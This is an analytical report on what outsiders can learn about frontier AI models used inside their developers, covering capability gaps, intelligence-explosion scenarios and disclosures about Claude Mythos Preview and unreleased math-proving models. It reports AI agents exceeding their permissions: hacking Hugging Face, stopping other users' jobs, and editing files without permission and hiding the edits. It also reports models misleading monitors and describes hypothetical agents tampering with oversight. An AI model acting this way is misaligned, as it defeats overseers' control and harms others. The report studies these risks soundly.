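# What outsiders can see of AI capabilities and AI use inside the companies that build them

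## Which signs of danger arise inside AI companies first

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models in its own work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other firms that train the most capable models use them for their own code and experiments, usually before customers get access. An unreleased model is one the public cannot use, though the company's staff may already use it every day. Some of the most revealing facts about AI's progress and dangers therefore emerge inside a few companies, and outsiders learn of them late or not at all.

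Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the first long treatment of the subject, count only systems that a developer keeps exclusively for itself. Kwon and Casper (2026) do the same in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company while customers also use them. The wider definition is more useful, because a model that rewrites its developer's training code affects the pace of AI progress whether or not anyone else can use it.

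### Why companies keep models inside

Some of the wait before release is ordinary caution. A company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, corrects its faults and trains it further, and it may find out what the model can do only when staff start using it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say the wait usually lasts weeks or months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launch. They give three weeks for GPT-5 and take the difference as a sign that the wait has shortened. The GPT-5 figure is weak evidence for this because it covers only the time that METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, had access before launch. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a note that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

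Companies also keep models in-house for commercial advantage. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, ask why a company would sell its competitors a tool that speeds up their research. They point out that Google had a coding assistant, trained on proprietary data, that only its own engineers could use, and that OpenAI had a model good enough for a gold medal at the leading mathematics competition months before it was due for release. Stix and colleagues argue that once models can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour these companies have, using such a model in-house may be worth far more than selling access to it.

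For now, AI companies also have reasons to release their models, since they earn their revenue from selling access and face pressure to release when rivals do. The balance between these reasons and the reasons to hold models back determines the size of the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the best model in use inside a company and the best one the public can use.

Many company safety policies, and much of the work of outside testers, concentrated on checks before public launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raised an early objection in January 2025. A powerful model can harm the public without being launched. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and if it works as an agent that takes many steps on its own, it can pursue goals that nobody gave it. Testing before launch suits a product such as a car, whose main danger falls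 on the buyer. METR compared developing powerful models to research on dangerous pathogens, where security rules apply long before anyone has a product to sell.

METR argued this from first principles and had no case to cite, but cases occurred in 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI agents went beyond their task during an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

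### Four rival scenarios

Writing on internal deployment repeatedly describes four possibilities for what may be happening. Three are threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, detailed enough to predict what people would see along the way. The fourth, more reassuring possibility is that AI progresses gradually and in public view.

In a **software-driven intelligence explosion inside one company**, AI systems improve AI software so effectively that progress accelerates sharply without new hardware. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). In Chan and colleagues' modern version, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better AI systems in turn. The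 loop is quick because a company can start using an improved model almost at once, whereas new chips take years.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate with *r* above 1 and fade with *r* below 1, as new ideas became harder to find faster than the workforce grew. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. This assumes no other bottlenecks, but experiments need computing power, training data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold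 for explosive progress.

**Gradual progress in public view.** In this scenario, those frictions persist. Companies release their models fairly soon after building them, and public products show fairly well what capabilities the companies have. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this describes the past decade, when outsiders could watch capabilities grow at a fairly predictable rate and prepare accordingly.

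**Misaligned agents within a company's systems.** A misaligned model has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Stix and colleagues imagine a system with the broad mission of improving AI research that comes to treat ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective as obstacles. Each success in quietly getting round a rule reinforces the habit. Such a system might hide copies of itself, tamper with the software that monitors it, or sabotage safety research that could expose it.

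**An executive and a small circle of trusted researchers with sole access to a far stronger model** could use it to gain power over competitors or an elected government. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, and corporate abuse usually needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail. Stix and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable AI workforce would remove both obstacles.

The scenarios can overlap. Stix and colleagues treat automated AI research as accelerating the dangers from misaligned agents and power-seeking insiders, so evidence of an explosion would also be a reason to worry more about those dangers. Explosion and gradual progress conflict the most, but they look alike from outside while a company keeps its best model to itself.

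### The quantities that outsiders cannot see

Three kinds of information, all held by the companies, would help most in distinguishing the scenarios: the capabilities of unreleased models, the scale of AI use in research, and how much work AI systems actually do without a person directing or checking each step. Charnock and colleagues have drafted questions for companies that would draw out similar information. They ask how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, and what share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to the internal models. They also ask whether the models typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

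How much engineers use AI can differ from how much they delegate to it. They may have AI write nearly all their code and still read every line, or they may hand over only a few projects but do so entirely. A high figure for either use or delegation would not establish that an intelligence explosion had begun. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, requires a loop that sustains itself, so that progress accelerates even with no growth in computing power or human staff. For that, models must become both more capable and more efficient. If they only become more capable, they can take on more research tasks, but a fixed stock of chips is spread thinly across those tasks. If they only become more efficient, each chip supplies more research labour, but the tasks that only people can do still hold back progress. A company statistic on the share of research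 done by AI is relevant to gains in capability but may miss gains in efficiency entirely. Tadepalli adds that the field has no agreed measure of AI research automation, the carrying out of AI research and development by AI systems.

| Scenario | Internal sign that would best reveal it | Public stand-in | How the stand-in can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-driven intelligence explosion | Software efficiency rises ever faster while chips and human staff stay constant, and AI does a growing share of the research | Benchmark scores of released models; figures that companies choose to publish | The company holds back its best models, so public scores stay on the old trend |
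| Gradual progress in public view | The capability gap stays small, and human researchers still set the pace | A smooth trend in public benchmark scores | The early months of a hidden explosion would leave the same smooth trend |
| Misaligned agents within a company's systems | Logs show agents evading monitors or exceeding their permissions; agents misbehave in staged tests where they seem unobserved | Incidents that harm outsiders; behaviour of the released version | Incidents that stay within the company reach nobody outside; the internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider access |
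| A few insiders with sole access | Access records show a very small group using a model far ahead of public ones | Leaks, resignations, company statements about who has access | A small circle leaks little, and confidentiality agreements bind those who leave |

Benchmark scores, the most common stand-in, also miss much of research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, observe that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and leave out tasks such as deciding which ideas to pursue. A model that scores well may also fail to raise productivity because of the frictions of a real workplace. They still treat capability tests as a leading indicator of whether AI *could* automate research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) classes the same tests, along with staff opinions and gains in computing efficiency, as lagging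 proxies for how far AI *has* automated it. Both descriptions can be right, because a model may have the ability before a company reorganises its work around it, and the public may see the score only after months of internal use.

### How much a sign should change a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose newspapers pile up on a neighbour's doorstep in 80 of every 100 weeks when the neighbour is on holiday, and in 4 of every 100 when the neighbour is home. The ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. If the odds of a holiday were one to four beforehand, seeing the pile raises them to five to one. Dark windows at three in the morning are about equally likely either way, so their ratio is close to 1 and they should barely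 change the odds.

Much public evidence about AI companies does little to distinguish gradual progress from an intelligence explosion. Three months without a startling release, for example, would be expected if progress were gradual, but also if an explosion were under way at a company that was withholding its best model. An internal record showing a year's ordinary efficiency gains achieved in five weeks, with no new chips or staff, would be much stronger evidence of an explosion, because gradual progress would almost never produce it.

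Outsiders need some idea of how a company decides what to publish before they can infer anything from what it has not published. If a company always published its best internal model's scores as soon as it had them, for example, a quarter with no jump in those scores would be real evidence against an explosion there.

### Why a release leaves traces that internal use does not

Once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can learn about it without the company's consent. Kwon and Casper note that customers report problems, researchers run their own analyses, journalists cover the results and competitors study the product. When a model stays inside the company, these people have nothing to examine and depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

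Stix and colleagues also argue that large purchases of hardware have helped outsiders notice advances in AI. An intelligence explosion driven by software would not need such purchases, so it "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

Internal deployment generates some signals, so Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the case when they write that it generates none. Their own discussion covers incident reports and whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues, in their work on measurement, think that outside groups could use public sources to estimate a company's research headcount and how it divides its computing power. But these estimates mainly help gauge the scale of AI use in research, and reveal little about what an unreleased model can do or how much staff delegate to it.

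Many internal models eventually reach the public, so for much of the evidence the problem is disclosure delay, the time between an event or capability arising inside a company and outsiders learning of it. The faster AI progresses, the further behind a given delay leaves outsiders. Stix and colleagues consider a case in which AI software normally becomes three times more efficient each year, until a company's internal model raises the yearly gain to nine times. A ninefold gain each year is a threefold gain every six months, so the company now makes a normal year's progress in half the time. If it held each model back for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the public would be behind by what used to be a full year's progress.

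## Claude Mythos Preview: a model in internal use for weeks before the public knew of it

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, in February 2026, and the company announced it in April. Anthropic later published the date when internal use began, so outsiders can measure the delay between first use and announcement.

### From first internal use to public release

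Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives 24 February as the date staff got an early version. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, usually published at release. Signs during training had suggested that this model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic kept a new model away from tools that would let it act on company systems while a team spent 24 hours checking whether it might do damage there. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after staff got the early version, which agrees with the "at least six weeks" given in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

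The public learned of the model sooner than Anthropic intended. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post about it was in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it "a step change". Because of the leak, the public waited 30 days to learn of the model instead of 42.

In April Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, for defensive security work, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

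Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public. The first model of its class open to the public was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June describes together with Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version. *Under the Radar*, by the US think tank America First Policy Institute, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals either model, and that Anthropic responded by shutting both off for everyone. Anthropic again kept Fable public and Mythos restricted for version 5.1, described in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, and for version 5.2, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

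| Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's staff get an early version |
| 26 March | 30 | A leak reveals the model's existence |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces it and opens restricted access |
| 8 May | 73 | METR posts its estimate of the model's time horizon |
| 9 June | 105 | Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5, the first public model of the class |
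| 30 June | 126 | The US government lifts its export controls on Fable 5 |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, might have shortened the wait. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* points out that the policy set no deadline for making that determination, and finds it unclear whether Anthropic broke the rule. It makes a stronger case that Anthropic broke a separate rule on public deployment, since many partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April. Because the determination had no deadline, outsiders could not have told, even after 30 days of silence, whether Anthropic had no such model or had one and had not yet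 decided how risky it was.

### What Anthropic disclosed about internal use

Anthropic wrote that staff had "widely used" the model in the later stages of its development. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, says that staff used the model in research, model training, security and work on safeguards. They often used it as an autonomous agent, sometimes with frequent human interaction and sometimes without. It could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though it was not fully reliable.

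These statements show that use was extensive but reveal little about how much work staff delegated to the model. "Widely" does not specify what share of staff or computing power was involved, and "with and without" does not specify how much work went unchecked. Charnock and colleagues cite the Mythos disclosures as a sign that companies can publish summaries of internal use without giving away trade secrets. They suggest that companies could share details of a model's autonomy with trusted outsiders in confidence.

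Anthropic disclosed more about misbehaviour. It reported a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. When asked to stop one evaluation job, the model stopped all users' similar jobs. In another incident, it found a way to edit files without permission and then made sure the edits would not appear in the change history. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. Anthropic also admitted that its 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, and that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

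This is useful evidence about the scenario of misaligned agents within a company's systems, but the wider public did not have it for six weeks. Some traces of the model's behavior were technically public all along. An early version posted internal technical material on an open web page against a user's wishes, and in a test it posted details of an exploit on several obscure websites. Before the leak, an outsider who found those pages would have had no reason to connect them with an unannounced model.

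### What a fourfold productivity gain measures

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary average. Anthropic did not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question alongside the figure.

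Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would leave Anthropic as well off as if it had no AI but each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour. According to the post, it is unclear whether Anthropic believes a claim this strong, but if the claim were true, it would justify a radically earlier forecast for advanced AI.

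The figure may overstate Mythos's contribution for several reasons. Staff were estimating how long their work would have taken without AI, which they could not observe. AI help may also have led them to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and counting those at full value inflates the gain. The baseline is no AI at all, so the figure also includes the gains from earlier models. If staff were already two and a half times as productive with the previous model, for example, Mythos would have added a factor of only 1.6.

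Even if individuals do work four times as fast, AI progress would not be four times faster, because the chips would run experiments no faster than before. A ten-day project might include six days of work by people and four days of waiting for experiments. If people worked four times as fast, their six days would shrink to one and a half, but the project would still take five and a half days, so it would go less than twice as fast.

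Anthropic made a similar argument and estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. It calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain staff reported. Suppose that multiplying researchers' output by *u* multiplies the pace of progress by *u* to some fixed power. If a 40-fold gain doubles the pace, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Anthropic did not publish its formula, so 1.3 is only an illustration.

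Other evidence from inside the company suggests a limited effect. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. During the first weeks of use, staff credited the model with several major independent research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that each was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, which is roughly two years of progress in one year, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

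### METR's measurement of the time horizon

A few outsiders could test the model before the announcement. METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, both did. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and posted its result on 8 May, more than five weeks later. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

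A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of known human length, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires a good number of tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If the model completes nearly all of them, the results give only a minimum for its time horizon. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its set has too few very long tasks.

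"At least" therefore reflects the limit of the task set, not a statistical guarantee, so the interval can extend below 16 hours. Its upper end is about six and a half times its lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. METR could not produce a precise figure even with early access. With earlier publication, the public would have learned sooner that the model was near the top of the scale, but not how far beyond it the model went.

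### A hidden jump, or a point near the trend

In mid-March, someone tracking released models would have judged Anthropic by Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. They would have assessed the public frontier correctly but underestimated what Anthropic had internally. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and it had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced such attacks reliably in Anthropic's later tests.

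The leak showed that people were wrong to think no stronger model existed. It was much weaker evidence of how much better the new model was, because a company might call its model a step change whether the improvement was large or moderate. The system card supplied test results, but commentators drew opposite conclusions from them.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's blog post, inferred a large hidden jump from the model's rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combined from many benchmarks. It converted that rise into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. The post compared this gain with the two months between the release of Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos. But staff had Mythos well before it was announced, and a rate calculated from public dates depends partly on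 how long the company kept each model internal.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, thought that Mythos was near the existing ECI trend. Anthropic placed the model above trend, but its own analysis gives Marcus's view some support. Anthropic calculated a version of the index using its internal benchmarks and found that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend line. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, so its score had wide error bars, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the score.

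The forecaster's figure of 87 hours is above the top of METR's interval, which is some evidence against a jump that large, though METR tested an early version of the model and its tasks are least reliable for horizons that long. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is inside the interval, so the result does not rule out that the horizon stayed the same. The stronger evidence for a jump comes from particular tests. On one set of AI research problems, outside testers found that Mythos rediscovered four of five key insights from unpublished work, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Together with the Firefox results, this makes a large advance in some abilities likely, but the size of the general advance remains uncertain.

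Even a large jump would not show that AI had caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant AI help. It conceded that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It gave some outside reviewers more information. If AI did speed up the making of Mythos, earlier models were responsible, so the jump cannot show the effect of Mythos itself, which would appear in its successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), relays Anthropic's August account of an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This is modest evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which one would expect further large jumps. The public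 has this evidence only because Anthropic chose to report on a model it did not plan to release.

### The argument about undisclosed models

The capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models remained after the company announced Mythos Preview. On 28 May, three months after staff had started using Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reported that its new Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond that model. Fable 5 narrowed the gap in June, but the America First Policy Institute describes Fable as weaker than Mythos in several areas, including AI research. Outsiders who test only the public version may therefore underestimate Mythos's ability to do AI research, which is the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

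The institute argues that government policy does not cover the best models because companies have not disclosed them. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government testing for models that companies plan to give to outsiders. It mentions models "under development", but the institute finds it unclear whether this gives officials any access to them. The June export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not mention successors. A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could therefore have kept using a stronger model that the government did not know about. The institute also worries that a foreign power might steal such a model and gain better tools for attack than American defenders had.

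It estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, but does not explain how it reached that figure. For Mythos, the gap was 30 days if measured to when the public knew of the model, 42 days to Anthropic's announcement, and 105 days to the system card for the first public model of its class. Mythos is also evidence against the institute's claim that companies use their best models for months before anyone outside learns of them, since partners were using it within weeks.

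The institute proposes three remedies: extending the voluntary tests to any model that matches or exceeds the company's best, requiring companies to give government agencies access to such models, or having companies report on them regularly, perhaps monthly. These remedies would inform officials without requiring companies to tell the public anything.

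## Unreleased models known only by their proofs and by employees' accounts

Outsiders eventually had a system card and a time-horizon estimate for Mythos Preview. In autumn 2026 they learned of other unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic less directly, through mathematical proofs that the models had helped produce and anyone could check, and through employees who told a reporter how strong the newest models were and how hard they were to control.

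Outsiders also first learned of OpenAI's gold-medal model of July 2025 through its proofs, which were for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Prediction markets with slightly stricter rules had put the chance of such a result that year below 20%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that Gary Marcus asked how much each problem had cost and whether the ability carried over to other fields, and that OpenAI did not say.

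### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Later that month the company claimed more than 100 solutions to long-standing open problems without naming the problems, and some mathematicians complained that they could not check the claims without proofs. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) attributes to the same model. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of problems solved is probably closer to 372 than to 722.

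OpenAI disclosed more about its method than it had in 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and followed one fixed procedure for most of the results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model's name, and published only the results it judged significant.

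On these figures, the success rate was roughly 372 in 4,000, or about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out minor successes, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong. The three-hour figure seems to cover only the successes. If the failed attempts used as much computing power as the successful ones, the total was equivalent to 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results.

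Some of the proofs have been checked more thoroughly than others. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. At that point, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the work, but the panel did not endorse the proofs. The panel asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematics on models that scientists cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

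### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude. He released no conventional paper because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

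Lean checks proofs using its kernel, a small program that tests each step against basic rules of logic. A proof that passes may still not solve the famous problem, because the code might state an easier one, assume something unproved or exploit a bug in the kernel. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*.

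The day after the announcement, volunteers answered all four in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had taken the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers by different authors accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

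Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family, which is narrower than what some people mean by "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis". Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the proof checkers produced the verdicts, and other people reproduced them.

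The theorem is therefore about as certain as a new result can be after a few days. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody yet claims to understand the whole argument. Alpöge warned that his own account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

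His theorem also confirms one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's own argument for it could still be wrong. The Navier–Stokes proof passed Lean's checks, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians dispute whether the theorem answers the original question.

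### What a checked proof leaves unknown

A proof can be checked without knowing who or what produced it. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and Anthropic declined to comment. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news outlet Axios, Mills (2026) says it was an unreleased "research" version. Alpöge had worked with Claude on the problem for about six weeks. If he used the unreleased version throughout, Anthropic's staff had it by early October, about seven weeks before Mills's report.

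The division of labour is also unclear. Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He says that he found a substitute for a technique that fails for whole numbers, that Claude worked out a crucial part of it, and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Anthropic gave a clearer account of an earlier project, in which Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. It said that Claude ran largely on its own for eleven days, and that people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal. But people had already proved the theorem, so that project cannot show how much Claude contributed to a discovery.

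No one can tell from a correct proof how many attempts came before it. Suppose one model proves a certain theorem in half its attempts and another in one attempt out of a hundred. The first has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and the second has a 95% chance in 300. Lean filters out the failed attempts with little effort, so a company could publish the same proof from either model.

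The resources used in each attempt vary greatly. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to a Guardian account relayed in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, while the same model's average October result took the equivalent of three hours. Companies usually keep failures private, but Anthropic disclosed that Claude had earlier failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, producing a lesser result about the zeta function along the way. Outsiders cannot tell whether the later success came from a better model, more computing power or Alpöge's guidance.

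Even so, the proof should greatly raise estimates of what AI can do in mathematics. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested in October that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The proof is much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. Mathematics suits training by trial and error unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so a model could be excellent at proofs without easing the bottlenecks in AI research.

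### What employees told Axios

Mills's report of 24 November covers abilities beyond mathematics. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They also said that in internal tests the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading version of it.

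Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff had also debated deploying future models only internally. Mills adds that internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company, and said Anthropic might slow its work even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that its internal models are much stronger, and neither says how much stronger they are. Anthropic's reply is also an argument against internal-only models, consistent with METR's warning about dangers before launch.

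### How much the accounts are worth

How much weight Mills's more than two dozen sources deserve depends on how many saw the evidence for themselves. Suppose each account is twice as likely if the capability gap is large as if it is small. Ten independent accounts would multiply the odds of a large gap by 1,024. If all ten people were repeating what they had heard about one internal demonstration, the odds would only double. Mills does not give the number of sources at each company or the number who had used the models, and some of the sources worked at neither company.

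Mills's direct quotations from a researcher are a forecast that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. The phrase "far more powerful" is Mills's summary of what sources said, and Mills gives no test score to support it. Mills also cites the mathematical proofs and the Hugging Face attack as signs of what unreleased models can do, so treating the report as wholly separate from those events counts some evidence twice.

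Anonymity makes it safer for people with first-hand knowledge to speak, but it also lets them exaggerate with few consequences. A few insiders have given their names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. These statements show that the worry is widespread and sincere, but they do not measure any model's capabilities.

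Some sources may have reasons to overstate the danger. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of researchers who challenge executives and shape policy, and such people gain influence when the public is alarmed. Rumours of a powerful secret model may also please investors. Anthropic had listed its shares only days before the report, and OpenAI was planning to do the same. Claims that a model is too dangerous to release also have a mixed record. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, the engineer Chip Huyen thought withholding it did little good because others could easily replicate the work.

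There are also reasons to understate it. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they speak to the press. Investors may dislike hearing that a company cannot safely sell its best product. On the day of Mills's report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time in early trading, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI* describes a business deal between Axios and OpenAI, which if anything gave Axios a reason to soften its coverage of the company.

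On-the-record statements support parts of the account. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting, about its unreleased "Model 2", that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

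In August, though, Anthropic described that model as only somewhat ahead of Mythos 5, a smaller gap than in the November testimony. Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic may have built a stronger model in the meantime, and Mills's sources were comparing internal models with public ones, which are weaker than Mythos 5. Test logs or named witnesses who had used the models could show which explanation is right.

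### Why the size of the gap remains unknown

Measuring the capability gap between internal and public models requires results from both on the same tasks, with similar computing power and human help. The proofs show only the internal models' successes. The employees compare the two but give no numbers.

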